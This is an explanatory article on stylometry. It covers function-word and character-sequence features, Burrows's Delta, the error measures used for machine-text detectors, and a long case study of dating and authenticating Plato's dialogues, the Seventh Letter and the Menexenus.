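# Using writing style to identify and date machine-written text, and how often it fails

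## What stylometry measures and how its errors are counted

Stylometry measures writing habits by counting features of a text, such as how often its most common words occur or where its commas fall. Scholars use these counts to judge who wrote a text and, less often, when. The Polish philosopher Wincenty Lutosławski set out the basics in 1890 while trying to put Plato's dialogues in order, and in the early 1960s Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used common words to settle who wrote twelve disputed *Federalist Papers*. Historians, literary critics and forensic linguists have used the method since. Now that large language models can produce prose by predicting one word after another, researchers also ask whether a person or a machine wrote a passage, which machine, and roughly when. Errors in these judgements can be counted in different ways, so the same method run on the same texts can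 look excellent or poor depending on which error rate a researcher reports.

### The features

The most popular features are function words, common grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "but" that mean little on their own. Scholars long relied instead on checklists of whatever had struck them in an author's known works, such as a pet adjective or a rare noun. *Function Words in Authorship Attribution* (Kestemont, 2014) explains two problems with that method. A rare word usually belongs to a subject or a genre, so its absence from a text about something else proves little. Imitators and forgers also notice an author's striking habits, and copy those first.

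Function words avoid some of this. Everyone who writes in a language has to use the same ones. They make up less than 0.04% of the vocabulary but over half of everyday speech, so even a fairly short text contains many of them. Their frequency depends less on topic than the frequency of nouns does, and writers seem not to think about them, which should make them hard to fake.

The evidence for that last claim is thin. Kestemont found support mainly in experiments on readers. People who count the letter "f" in a short sentence commonly miss the ones in "of", and many overlook a doubled "the". But writers may take more care over small words than readers do. Stylometry can rely on a weaker assumption that researchers can test directly, which is that a habit stays fairly steady within one writer and differs between writers.

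*Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang 2023) surveys many tests of authorship identification. In one, eight Dutch literature students each wrote nine texts on fixed topics in three genres. With two students at a time as candidates, comparing the frequencies of 60 function words identified the correct writer in 81.5% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Using 50 function words and eight punctuation marks raised accuracy to 88.1%. The topics and genres matched in that experiment, which matters because function-word frequencies can also vary with topic. In Greek newspaper articles by two authors, the frequencies of four out of ten common function words differed significantly between culture and politics.

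The main alternative is to count character sequences, which are overlapping runs of a few characters, including spaces. For example, "big cat" yields "big", "ig ", "g c", " ca" and "cat". These sequences capture short function words, endings such as "-ing", spelling preferences and punctuation. They also suit languages that put grammar inside the word. Kestemont's example is the Latin *ensi*, "with a sword", where the final letter has the same function as the English preposition and a count of whole words would miss it. Wang describes a comparison of 39 kinds of feature on one collection of newspaper columns, in which sequences of two and three characters were the most successful single family. But character sequences also capture pieces of topic words. In another experiment in the survey, a classifier using three-character sequences classified every text correctly, but its accuracy fell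 to 44.6% when the researchers tested each author on a kind of fan fiction absent from that author's training texts.

Punctuation is useful and easy to count. Adding it to a list of common words raised correct attributions among forty newspaper columnists from 45% to 61%, though some of the commas in a published text may be an editor's. Sentence length is among the oldest measures and one of the weaker ones, since it reduces a whole text to an average. It was misleading for the two Greek journalists, because the one who wrote longer sentences about culture wrote the shorter ones about politics.

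### Attribution, verification and dating

Attribution means choosing the most likely author from several candidates. Verification means deciding whether a given author wrote a text, when the true author may not be among those known. Attribution only requires ranking the candidates, while verification requires deciding how similar the text must be to the given author's writing to count as theirs. Attribution gets harder as the number of candidates grows. Wang cites a study in which counts of three-character sequences identified the correct author about 80% of the time with two candidates and about 11% with 145.

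Dating a text means estimating when it was written, which depends on writing habits changing over time. Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026), in *When Writing Style Drifts*, object to the popular phrase "linguistic fingerprint" because style, unlike a fingerprint, varies with audience, topic and medium and changes over the years. They tested verification on German forum posts, reviews and fan fiction from 2004 to 2025. As the gap between two texts grew towards ten years, F1 scores fell by as much as 0.21. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of same-author pairs a system finds with how often it is right when it reports one.

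Changes in a writer's style over time make verification less reliable, but dating depends on them. If a writer's habits change in a consistent direction, how far they have changed in an undated text can hint at its date. Style also changes across whole literary periods. Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, mapped Russian literary works from the eighteenth century to the twenty-first by their word frequencies, and the works tended to group by time of composition. Patterns of change in individual writers are harder to apply to other writers. In a study of 22 American authors that Wang reports, a statistical model using grammatical features predicted the year of publication with a typical error of 4.4 to 5.9 years for the writers it was fitted to and their close contemporaries, and did significantly worse on others.

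### Burrows's Delta, step by step

The best-known tool for attribution is Delta, a measure of the distance between two texts that the literary scholar John Burrows proposed in the early 2000s. It needs no training and almost no computing power, and a person can check it by hand.

Burrows's Delta begins with a list of the most frequent words in a whole collection of texts. *Testing Burrows's 'Delta'* reports that Burrows's demonstration used the 150 most frequent words in verse by twenty-five poets of the English Restoration; later work often uses 500 to 2,000. For each text, the analyst converts each word's count to a percentage of the text's total words, so that texts of different lengths can be compared.

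The analyst then standardises each percentage by subtracting the word's average percentage across the reference collection and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely texts in the collection spread around that average. The result is called a z-score. If "the" averages 6.0% with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, a text in which "the" makes up 6.5% of the words scores 1.0, and a text at 5.75% scores −0.5. Without this step, a slight change in "the" would outweigh a doubling of "upon", because "the" is much more common.

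Delta is then the average, over all n words, of the absolute difference between the two texts' scores:

Δ(text 1, text 2) = (1/n) × Σ |z(text 1) − z(text 2)|

Finally, the analyst computes Delta from the disputed text to each candidate and picks the smallest. Here is the whole calculation for two candidates and three words, with invented scores:

| Word | Disputed text | Author A | Difference from A | Author B | Difference from B |
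|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 1.6 |
| of | −0.5 | −0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| but | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average (Delta) | | | 0.30 | | 0.97 |

Author A is the closer match overall by a clear margin, even though B is closer on "but". Delta is meant to combine many weak clues, none of which is decisive.

A text by someone other than A or B might have scores of −2.0, 2.5 and −1.8, giving a Delta of 2.83 to A and 1.70 to B. Neither author writes anything like this, but the rule assigns the text to B because that Delta is smaller. The procedure always selects one of the candidates, and the ranking alone doesn't show whether any of them wrote the text. *The Un-Platonic Menexenus* (Koentges 2020) reports an extreme case, in which a dialogue from the Platonic collection matched Lucian better than it matched the rest of Plato, although Lucian was not yet born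 when it was written.

Pronin and Kazartsev point out that the distance between any two authors depends on the other texts in the reference collection, because every text contributes to the standardisation. In the formula, the averages cancel when one score is subtracted from another, but the standard deviations remain. If the collection were more varied and "the" had a standard deviation of 1.0 point instead of 0.5, every difference in "the" would count half as much. Two analysts using different collections can therefore get different answers for the same disputed text and candidates, without either making a mistake.

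### The cosine variant and trees

Cosine Delta uses the same z-scores but measures distance differently. It treats each text's scores as an arrow in a space with one dimension per word. The distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so it runs from 0 (same direction) to 2 (opposite directions). In the example above, the disputed text is 0.09 from author A and 1.88 from author B. The two measures disagree about a text that exaggerates the disputed text's habits, scoring 2.0, −1.0 and 0.4. Burrows's Delta puts it 0.57 from the disputed text, further away than author A, while Cosine Delta puts it at exactly 0 because the two arrows point in the same direction.

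Wang describes a comparison on 75 novels in each of three languages, which traced the advantage of recent Delta variants to scaling every text's word-frequency vector to the same length. Authors apparently differ in which words they use more or less than average, not in how far each word strays from the average. Cosine Delta was also among the best measures in Pronin and Kazartsev's attribution tests on 639 Russian works by 89 authors.

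Once software has measured the distance between every pair of texts, it can also group them without any candidate authors, which is called clustering. In the most common form, the program joins the two closest texts, then the next closest pair or group, and continues until all the texts are joined in one tree. Burrows, in *Textual Analysis*, did this with forty long English poems, mostly from 1660 to 1700, using 150 common words and a measure related to Delta that squares the differences. Such a tree should be read from the tips inward, because poems that join early are alike, while poems that are only next to each other along the edge may have little in common. For seventeen of the forty poems, the set included at least one other by the same poet, and the program grouped thirteen of those seventeen with the poet's other work.

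Burrows then used only 69 connecting and intensifying words ("and", "of", "but", "more"), and the tree sorted authors about as well as before. With 54 articles, pronouns and common verb forms, it made fourteen errors on twenty poems, compared with four or five earlier, and seemed to sort by kind of writing (monologue, dialogue, narrative, reflection) instead of by author. One satire stood apart from nearly all the other texts because its author had written so much of it in the present tense. A tree shows which texts have similar word frequencies, but the analyst has to work out whether the similarity comes from the author, the genre or the decade. The tree also connects every text to others, even when they are unrelated.

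### Why a language model has a style

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. A low "temperature" setting favors the most likely tokens, and a "top-p" of 0.9 keeps only the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Trigram–Cosine Stylometric Delta* (Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya, 2025) used Delta to separate real Russian diary entries from machine-written imitations generated at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. Each draw is random, but the probabilities all come from one fixed set of numbers that the model learned in training. If those numbers make "however" more likely than "but" in places where most people prefer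 "but", the difference will not show in a single sentence, though it probably will over a few hundred such places. Developers train and tune their models differently, so these tendencies differ between models, much as they do between people. They also shift when a user asks for another style or changes the settings.

Identifying the model that wrote a passage can mean naming its lab (Anthropic), its family (Claude Opus) or its version (Claude Opus 5.5). If Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a passage and the answer is "Claude Sonnet 5.5", the lab is right but the family and version are wrong. The same set of answers can therefore score well by lab and badly by version. Accuracy by version can never exceed accuracy by lab, because any answer that gets the version right also gets the lab right.

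### Counting the errors

A detector is a program or model that labels a text human-written or machine-written. Its false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it labels machine-written. Its detection rate is the share of machine-written texts that it labels correctly, and its false negative rate is the share that it labels human-written. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 texts of each kind and flags 20 of the human-written texts and 850 of the machine-written texts as machine-written. Its false positive rate is 2%, its detection rate is 85%, and its false negative rate is 15%.

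Its accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is 91.5%. This is the figure people most like to quote, and it hides a good deal. A detector with a false positive rate of 16% and a false negative rate of 1% would have the same accuracy on these texts, yet it would accuse sixteen of every hundred honest writers instead of two. Accuracy also depends on the mixture. Run the original detector on 1,900 human-written and 100 machine-written texts, and its accuracy rises to about 97% although nothing about it has improved. A program that labeled every text human-written would score 95% on that collection and catch nothing. (The mixture also affects how far to trust a single positive result, which is a separate problem.)

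Balanced accuracy accounts for uneven class sizes by averaging the share of correct labels in each class. Pronin and Kazartsev used it because some of their Russian authors had many more works in the collection than others. Balanced accuracy still combines the two kinds of error into one number.

Most detectors produce a score, and the user or developer must choose the threshold above which a text counts as machine-written. Lowering the threshold catches more machine-written text but also flags more human-written text by mistake. Comparing detectors is fairer when they are all held to the same false positive rate. For a rate of 1%, the researcher finds the threshold that only 1% of human-written texts exceed, then reports the share of machine-written texts that exceed it. This share is the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate. The human-written texts should resemble those the detector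 will be used on, since a threshold set on news articles may flag far more than 1% of student essays. The sample also needs to be large enough, because 1% of 100 texts is a single text, and even a detector that flags none of 300 human-written texts could have a false positive rate of about 1%.

Papers often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen machine-written text scores higher than a randomly chosen human-written one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC covers every possible threshold, including those nobody would use, a detector can have a high AUC and still be useless in practice. For example, if 5% of human texts score above every machine text and the other 95% score below every machine text, the AUC is 0.95, but the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate is zero.

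Attribution tests can overstate a method's accuracy when they use a closed set, where the true source is always among the candidates. In an open set, the true source may be missing. Delta cannot answer "neither", but this limitation causes no errors in a closed-set test. *Open Set Authorship Attribution toward Demystifying Victorian Periodicals* (Badirli, Borgo Ton and colleagues, 2019) found that a simple classifier could attribute Victorian texts almost perfectly in a closed set, but that an open set with many candidates needed a more robust one.

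The obvious remedy is to set a cut-off and name nobody if even the closest candidate falls beyond it. Choosing the cut-off is hard. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, note that one cut-off has to serve for every text, while scores vary with a text's length, topic and genre as well as its author. With Delta, a short text tends to be far from every candidate, including its true author, because its word frequencies are erratic. One way to address this is the impostors method, which adds texts by unrelated writers and tests whether the disputed text is closer to the candidate's writing than to theirs.

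Refusing to answer when in doubt can also lose correct attributions. Wang reports a test with 10,000 bloggers as candidates, in which a method that always named someone was right 46% of the time. Withholding doubtful answers raised its precision, the share of named authors who were correct, to 93.2%, but its recall, the share of all texts for which it named the right author, was 39.3%. Both percentages are needed to judge the method. The rule for deciding matters just as much when there are fewer candidates. One method, which attributes early modern plays by how function words follow one another, had a claimed success rate of 93.6%. An audit found that this rate came from naming whichever candidate scored lowest; under the method's own stricter criterion, it was 72.3% overall and 30.8% for George Chapman's plays.

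## How style was used to date and authenticate Plato's dialogues

Plato wrote for some fifty years, and several of his doctrines changed considerably. To identify his final views, a reader needs to know which dialogues came last, but ancient writers left almost no record of this. In *Stylometry and chronology* (1992), Leonard Brandwood accepted only one outside report as likely to be reliable, Aristotle's statement that the *Laws* is later than the *Republic*. Two later writers repeat it and add that the *Laws* was still an unrevised draft on wax tablets when Plato died. The dialogues also contain a few cross-references. The *Statesman* refers back to the *Sophist*, and the *Timaeus* announces the *Critias* as its sequel, but other apparent references are less definite.

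Scholars long ordered the dialogues by assuming that Plato began by reporting Socrates' views, then worked out theories of his own, and in old age turned them into fixed doctrine. Debra Nails (1992), in *Ledger, Re-counting Plato and Thesleff, Studies in Platonic Chronology*, called this reasoning circular, because scholars used their views of Socrates and Plato to order the dialogues and then used the order to support those views. Counting words seemed to avoid this problem, since how often a particle occurs doesn't depend on what anyone thinks Plato believed.

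### Counting towards the *Laws*

Scholars usually looked for a stylistic habit that differs between the *Republic* and the *Laws*, counted it in the other dialogues, and ranked them by how close they came to the *Laws*. A dialogue that shares its habits with the *Laws* should date from about the same years. Paul Keyser's *Stylometric Method and the Chronology of Plato's Works* (1992), a review of Brandwood's book about these studies, examines more than twenty of them and recalculates many of the figures.

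The Scottish classicist Lewis Campbell began dating Plato's dialogues by style in 1867, with the *Sophist* and the *Statesman*. He counted the words that each shared only with the *Timaeus*, *Critias* and *Laws*, three dialogues he took to be late, and noticed a stately sentence rhythm. He knew that subject matter affects vocabulary, so he concluded only that the two dialogues belong with the late ones. In 1874 Friedrich Blass arrived at much the same group by looking at hiatus, where a word ending in a vowel is followed by one starting with a vowel. Greeks thought it ugly, and Plato seems to have begun avoiding it at some point. In 1881 Wilhelm Dittenberger found that certain phrases built on the particle *mēn* occur in the late dialogues and in some others, including the *Republic* and *Phaedrus*, but not in the rest.

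In 1886 Martin Schanz made a neater comparison, between two Greek expressions that mean nearly the same thing, *tōi onti* and *ontōs* ("really"). The *Republic* has 41 uses of *tōi onti* and 9 of *ontōs*, the *Phaedrus* has 8 and 6, the *Sophist* has 1 and 22, and the *Laws* has none and 52. Since a writer can use either one, the comparison largely avoids the problem that some subjects call for the word more often than others.

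Most of the other counts lack that advantage. Dittenberger counted occurrences per page, but a page of rapid conversation has many more places for a short reply than a page of monologue. Constantin Ritter, who wrote the first book on the method in 1888, saw the problem and measured each reply as a share of all the common replies in the dialogue. He also collected more than forty features that seemed to mark the late works. He recorded only whether each one appeared in a dialogue, so a feature that occurred once counted as much as one that occurred dozens of times. The resulting scores ranged from 1 for the *Euthyphro* to 42 for the *Laws*.

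Wincenty Lutosławski compared Plato's dialogues using 500 weighted features of style. A feature earned one unit if it occurred once in a dialogue, two if it occurred a few times, three if more than once every twelve pages, and four if more than once every two pages. He used the totals to judge how close each dialogue was to the late group. Keyser illustrates how crude the weights were with the *Gorgias*, which earns three units for answering a question with a rhetorical question 16 times and would have earned three for only five. Kovalev (2024), in *From Classics to Digital Philology*, traces the modern sense of "stylometry" to a talk Lutosławski gave in Oxford in May 1897; the word had previously meant the art of measuring columns.

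Walter Janell returned to hiatus in 1901 and separated the kinds that Plato seems to have tolerated, such as those after "and" or the article, from those he seems to have disliked. In most of the dialogues, the disliked kinds occur between 28 (*Menexenus*) and 46 (*Laches*) times a page. In seven works they occur nine times a page or fewer, and in one of those less than once. The seven are the *Sophist*, *Statesman*, *Philebus*, *Timaeus*, *Critias*, *Laws* and *Epinomis*. The *Epinomis* is a short continuation of the *Laws* that some ancient writers attributed to Plato's student Philip of Opus.

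Janell's method was somewhat circular, because he decided which kinds of hiatus to excuse partly by seeing which ones stayed common in the late dialogues. But the difference is very large, and Brandwood found a similar one when he counted hiatus as a share of the opportunities for it. Even the tolerated kind became rarer. In the *Cratylus*, 41% of all instances of *kai* ("and") produce hiatus, compared with 24% in the *Statesman*, a dialogue of nearly the same length.

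### A reply formula, worked through

Keyser's recalculation of one of Ritter's features shows this evidence at its best. The feature is a family of replies meaning roughly "I do" or "it seems so to me". For each group of dialogues, Keyser calculated the percentage of all reply formulae that belong to this family. The figure after ± indicates how far that percentage could easily be off because of chance and differences between the dialogues in the group.

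| Keyser's group | Dialogues | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| "Early" | *Laches*, *Charmides*, *Euthydemus*, *Cratylus*, *Euthyphro*, *Gorgias*, *Meno* | 16 ± 4% |
| "Middle" | *Phaedo*, *Theaetetus*, *Republic* | 6.3 ± 1.1% |
| "Late" | *Phaedrus*, *Sophist*, *Statesman*, *Philebus*, *Timaeus*, *Laws* | 0.52 ± 0.45% |

The groups are well separated, but the *Phaedrus* is in an odd place. Its figure is 1.4 ± 1.4%, while the other late dialogues average 0.5 ± 0.4%. The gap is 0.9 percentage points, and the combined uncertainty (the square root of the sum of the two squared uncertainties) is about 1.5. Dividing the gap by the uncertainty gives a ratio of 0.6, far below the 2 that statisticians usually require before they call a difference real. The same calculation gives 3.4 for the gap to the early group and about 2.8 for the gap to the middle one, so the *Phaedrus* is late by this feature.

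The hiatus test does not class the dialogue as late, because it is not among the seven in which Janell found that Plato avoided hiatus. Its use of the two phrases for "really" places it somewhere between the *Republic* and the *Sophist*. Most scholars today group it with the *Republic*.

Keyser made the same calculation for replies in the form of a rhetorical question and again found three distinct groups, at 5.2 ± 2.2%, 13.0 ± 2.4% and 23.1 ± 3.5%. The *Phaedrus* is still in the top group, but the *Phaedo* moves from "middle" to "early" and the *Euthyphro* from "early" to "middle". Chance alone would be unlikely to produce either set of groups, and at least one set must reflect something besides date. Keyser saw no particular reason to think that either division was chronological.

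### Objections to the ranking

Keyser complains most often that nobody calculated uncertainties. Brandwood, for instance, used Dittenberger's counts of two Greek words for "like" or "as" to describe a steady decline across three groups of dialogues, from 0.80 to 0.61 to 0.40. With uncertainties, the figures become 0.80 ± 0.15, 0.61 ± 0.08 and 0.40 ± 0.07. Chance could produce a gap as large as the first about a quarter of the time, and a gap as large as the second about one time in twenty. Brandwood had also put the dialogues into their supposed order before computing the averages, so the decline couldn't confirm that order.

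Some trends remain after this treatment but do not give a usable sequence. The share of simple questions that begin with the particle *ara* rises from 11 ± 3% in the *Meno* through 21 ± 2% in the *Republic* to 34 ± 4% in the *Laws* and 36 ± 7% in the *Statesman*. Keyser accepts that the overall rise is real, but neighbouring dialogues differ by less than their uncertainties, so the list cannot be divided into periods.

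The assumption that Plato's style moved in one direction is a harder problem, because Blass's own hiatus figures don't fit it. He found 29 cases per ten printed pages in the first book of the *Laws*, 20 in the *Philebus*, 6 in the *Timaeus*, 2 in the *Sophist* and 1 in the *Statesman*. If less hiatus means a later date, the *Laws* is the earliest of the five, although nearly everyone thinks it was the last. Plato may have stopped caring about hiatus, or the *Laws* may have more of it because it is an unrevised draft. Either way, the count separates these works from the rest of Plato but can't put them in order.

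The most sophisticated attempt at a finer order used the rhythm of sentence endings. Every sentence has an ending, so the problem of unequal opportunities mostly disappears. If each of the last five syllables is either long or short, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns. In his doctoral thesis of 1958, Brandwood took samples from the *Republic* and the *Laws* and calculated what percentage of sentences in each ended in each pattern. He divided the *Laws* percentage by the *Republic* percentage and took the natural logarithm. One pattern ends 1.980% of sentences in the *Laws* sample and 0.823% in the *Republic* sample, which gives a ratio of 2.406 and a logarithm of 0.878. Patterns that are commoner in the *Republic* get negative numbers. The score of any other work is the sum over all the patterns:

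score = Σ pᵢ × ln(Lᵢ / Rᵢ)

where pᵢ is the percentage of its sentences that end in pattern i, and Lᵢ and Rᵢ are the percentages for the *Laws* and *Republic*. A higher score means a rhythm closer to that of the *Laws*.

| Work | Score | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| *Republic* VIII–X | −38.5 | 3.8 |
| *Timaeus* | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| *Sophist* | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| *Critias* | 8.3 | 6.2 |
| *Statesman* | 23.6 | 2.9 |
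| *Philebus* | 29.3 | 2.8 |
| *Laws* I–III | 31.5 | 2.7 |

Brandwood did calculate uncertainties here. With them he could separate the *Timaeus*, *Sophist* and *Critias* from the *Statesman*, *Philebus* and *Laws*, but he could not order the works within either group. He and the statistician D. R. Cox published a related model in 1959, using another scholar's counts. In his later book, Brandwood thought it unreasonable to doubt the sequence *Timaeus*, *Critias*, *Sophist*, *Statesman*, *Philebus*, *Laws*.

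Giving each dialogue a single score will always produce an order, because any list of numbers can be sorted. The order indicates dates only if Plato's stylistic habits changed steadily from the *Republic* to the *Laws*. Keyser checked Cox and Brandwood's data for the dialogues in between and found that no sequence of them, including the one Cox and Brandwood favored, fits the assumption of steady change.

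In 1970, the statisticians David Wishart and Stephen Leach compared the rhythms of whole sentences in 33 samples from ten works and mapped them so that similar samples lay close together. A flat map distorted the distances between samples very little, with a "stress" of 0.038 on a measure where 0 means no distortion. Placing the samples on a single line, as a chronology requires, raised the stress to 0.384. So Plato's rhythm varied in at least two ways, and time can account for at most one of them. The choice of samples may have added to this variation, since all five from the *Phaedrus* came from speeches.

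Keyser thought the worst failing was that scholars had almost never tried their tests on texts whose author or date they already knew. He praised one exception, Milton Brown's 1963 study of the letters of Ignatius, an early Christian bishop. Scholars agree that Ignatius wrote some of those letters and that a much later writer imitated him in the others. Brown could therefore check which measures distinguished the two writers. Sentence length and word order did not, but frequent use of certain compound words did. Without such trials, a difference between two dialogues can be statistically solid and still be no evidence of when Plato wrote them.

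Gerard Ledger ran trials before his 1989 study of Plato. He divided texts into 1,000-word samples and counted how many words in each contained a given letter, ended in it, or had it second from last. He tried the resulting 37 counts on Plato and six other Greek prose authors. A procedure that was given the correct groups in advance misplaced 17 of 111 samples when it used nine of the counts, but only one when it used nineteen. Keyser (1991), in *Re-Counting Plato*, took the failures in the trials as proof that letter-counting doesn't work. Nails thought this unfair, since Ledger had reported the failures to show what needed improving before he went on.

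Ledger did test his method, as Nails says, but he tested it on authorship, which doesn't show that it can date works. He never misattributed a sample from the orator Isocrates, whose works span forty years, and a measure that stays so steady over that time may be poor at telling one decade from another. A proper test of dating would hide the dates of a writer's many dated works and check whether the counts recovered their order.

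The precision of Ledger's Plato results was also doubtful. In one run the *Philebus* scored 1.4887 and the *Menexenus* 0.7483. Ledger hadn't given full uncertainties, so Keyser estimated an uncertainty of about 1 for each score, which makes the difference between the two scores only about half its own uncertainty. The four decimal places were meaningless, but Ledger still proposed a nearly complete order of the dialogues.

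### Trees without an early period

Ledger used the computer mainly to refine the ranking. In *Stylometry Against Stylometry*, Alieva (2025) instead asked whether the three periods appear when the analysis doesn't assume them. She compared the dialogues by their most frequent words, using a cosine form of Delta, and grouped them into trees. A single tree was unreliable because its shape changed with the number of words, the distance measure and the rule for joining groups. So she borrowed a technique that biologists use on family trees of species. The computer draws a random selection from the list of words, builds a tree from it, and repeats this many times. A grouping that appears in most of the trees probably doesn't depend on a few particular words.

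She also drew networks, which can show that a dialogue resembles two groups at once. A tree hides such conflicts because it must put each dialogue on one branch, and a consensus tree shows only the divisions found in more than half of the runs.

The "late" dialogues formed the dominant cluster in every experiment, but no "early" group appeared. Some pairs consistently grouped together, such as the *Meno* with the *Cratylus*, and the *Lysis* with the first book of the *Republic*. The short *Clitophon* did not clearly fit any group.

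In *Новая количественная модель Платоновского корпуса 2. Филогенетические методы в стилометрии* (2025), Alieva uses stylometry to argue against dating the dialogues by stylometry. Part of her evidence comes from dialogues that ancient editors already considered spurious, which earlier studies had usually left out. In her experiments, these often grouped with the "Socratic" dialogues, the short conversations that handbooks call early. Plato's school went on producing such pieces long after his death. If a text written that late can resemble an early dialogue, the resemblance is poor evidence of an early date. The texts may simply share a lively question-and-answer style.

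### The six late dialogues

The *Sophist*, *Statesman*, *Philebus*, *Timaeus*, *Critias* and *Laws* differ in style from Plato's other dialogues. Vocabulary, hiatus, particles, replies and common words all point to roughly the same set, and Nails found that this was the one point on which all sides agreed. Scholars further infer that the set is late. Aristotle supplies a date relative to the *Republic* for only one of the six, and the others are dated by resemblance. Alieva asks in her summary of the cluster, "but is it really late?" The usual answer, that it is, remains the most plausible, since it would be surprising if Plato had adopted such a distinctive style, dropped it for the *Republic* and taken it up again for the *Laws*, though the counts alone don't rule that out.

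Nails describes Holger Thesleff's view that an ageing Plato with failing eyesight probably worked with a secretary, possibly Philip of Opus, and that this may help explain the heavier style of the six dialogues. If so, they would still be late, but part of the difference in style would come from the secretary. Thesleff also thought that Plato revised many dialogues over the years. A revised dialogue has no single date, and a count made on the finished text would mix writing from different periods.

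Some scholars still defend finer divisions. *Stylometry and Chronology* (2022), a chapter in the second edition of the *Cambridge Companion to Plato*, argues for a middle group consisting of the *Republic*, *Parmenides*, *Phaedrus* and *Theaetetus*, but finds little basis for ordering anything earlier. Brandwood's chapter in the first edition went further and also arranged the dialogues in a probable order within the groups. Alieva (2024), in *Pseudoplatonica*, notes that most scholars still accept three groups, often with the reservation that only the late one is at all secure. Keyser gave the whole chronology the Scottish verdict "Not Proven", and wrote that neither he nor anyone else knew more about the order than Campbell had in 1867.

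### The *Seventh Letter*

Scholars have also used these counts to decide whether Plato wrote a work at all. The most contested case is the *Seventh Letter*, in which Plato, or someone writing as Plato, describes his part in the politics of Syracuse. In 1968 Levison, Morton and Winspear argued that Plato didn't write it. They compared it with the *Apology*, Socrates' defence speech, and found differences in sentence length and in the use of *kai* ("and") and *de*, a light connecting word between "and" and "but" in meaning. They also examined the rhythm of sentence endings.

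Brandwood replied a year later that they had chosen the wrong text for comparison. The *Apology* is a speech to a jury and includes a cross-examination, while the letter is mostly narrative. In the cross-examination, 56% of the sentences have ten words or fewer, compared with 30% in the rest of the speech. So Brandwood compared the letter with passages of the *Laws* that contain almost no conversation. He ran three comparisons, and in each the difference in sentence lengths was well within what chance would explain.

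His figures for *de* show how much genre can affect style. In the final book of the *Laws*, *de* links 50% of sentences in monologue to the one before, but only 15% in conversation. In the final book of the *Republic*, it links 50% of sentences in the closing myth and 12% in the conversation before it. The monologues match almost exactly, although Plato wrote the two works at different stages of his life, while the monologue and conversation within each book look like the work of different authors.

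The letter's figure, 38%, was lower than Brandwood had expected for continuous prose. It was close to the figures for the *Timaeus* (38%) and the fifth book of the *Laws* (36%), while other books of the *Laws* ran from 50% to 60%. He noticed that the high figures came from passages listing regulations, where one sentence after another begins "and if anyone…". He thought of this explanation only after seeing the numbers, which weakens it a little, but he supported it by counting the word for "if", which is most frequent in those books.

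The letter's rhythm score was 23.6, the same as that of the *Statesman*. If the letter is genuine, Plato wrote it in the last seven years of his life, after his friend Dion died in 354 BC, so a late score is expected. This is about the closest the debate comes to testing the method on a text of known date. But the date is known only if the letter is genuine, and the rhythm score was part of the evidence that it is.

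Larger machine-learning models have not removed this kind of difficulty. Perry (2021), in *Examining the Authenticity of Plato’s Epistle VII through Deep Learning*, trained a neural network to assign passages of roughly 100 words to Plato or to one of six other Greek prose authors. It was right on 89.28% of test passages, compared with 70.93% for a simpler statistical model. It classified most of the letter as Platonic but found two doubtful stretches. One almost exactly matches the section of political advice to the Sicilians, which some scholars already suspected was a later insertion.

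That match is interesting because nobody gave the network the boundaries of the section. But the network misclassifies about one in nine passages whose author is known, and the section's political advice differs in subject and tone from the narrative around it, which could also explain the match. The network could also choose from only seven authors. None was a pupil of Plato's, though a pupil would be a likelier forger than the six authors other than Plato.

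*Investigating Computational Methods for Authorship Verification* (2022), a thesis from the University of Pavia, compares the letter with works by Plato and Xenophon only. It uses sequences of characters and of parts of speech, and favors Plato as the author. It sensibly selects the works that best represent Plato's late style before training the models, so that the letter would not seem unlike Plato merely because it was late. But the result mainly shows that the letter's style is closer to Plato's than to Xenophon's, and Xenophon was never a serious candidate.

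### The *Menexenus* and the doubtful dialogues

In the *Menexenus*, Socrates recites a funeral speech that he says he learned from Aspasia, the companion of the statesman Pericles. In Koentges's experiments, the dialogue's style matched Lucian's better than Plato's. He compared 800 Greek works, about 22 million words, using 225 combinations of feature list and distance measure. In 201 of them, the *Menexenus* did not group with any of Plato's other works. These 201 results are far from independent, because many of the combinations overlap. A list of the 500 most common words, for example, contains the 300 most common. Still, the dialogue is plainly unusual, and Koentges concluded that Plato didn't write it.

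Koentges considered and rejected the alternative explanation that the *Menexenus* differs from Plato's other dialogues because a funeral speech doesn't sound like a conversation. The Greek orators tended to appear near one another on his maps, but the *Menexenus* did not appear near them. It also used *kai* unusually often, even compared with the orators.

Alieva thought Koentges had compared the *Menexenus* with the wrong texts. The most famous Greek funeral speech, by Pericles, is inside Thucydides' *History*, and Koentges had treated the *History* as one long work, so the narrative outweighed the speeches. Alieva extracted the speeches of Pericles, Nicias and Alcibiades, added a funeral speech attributed to Lysias, and clustered all the texts by their use of the 200 most frequent words. The nearest neighbours of the *Menexenus* were now Lysias and the extracts from Thucydides. Genre explains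 part of this, and deliberate imitation probably explains the rest, since Socrates says in the dialogue that Aspasia composed Pericles' speech and glued this one together from the leftovers.

Her result removes most of the stylistic case against Plato's authorship of the *Menexenus*, but it doesn't show that he wrote it. The remaining evidence is two passages in Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, one of which cites what Socrates says "in the funeral oration". Koentges points out that Aristotle names neither Plato nor the *Menexenus* there, and that elsewhere in the *Rhetoric* he mentions Socrates when he has other writers in mind. Alieva finds the references hard to explain away and, without other grounds for suspicion, accepts the traditional attribution. Her position seems stronger, given how much the choice of comparison texts changed the results. Koentges also notes that several works scholars have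 long doubted, including the *Second Alcibiades*, are closer to Plato's usual style than the *Menexenus* is, so anyone who accepts the *Menexenus* can't reject those works for their distance from that style.

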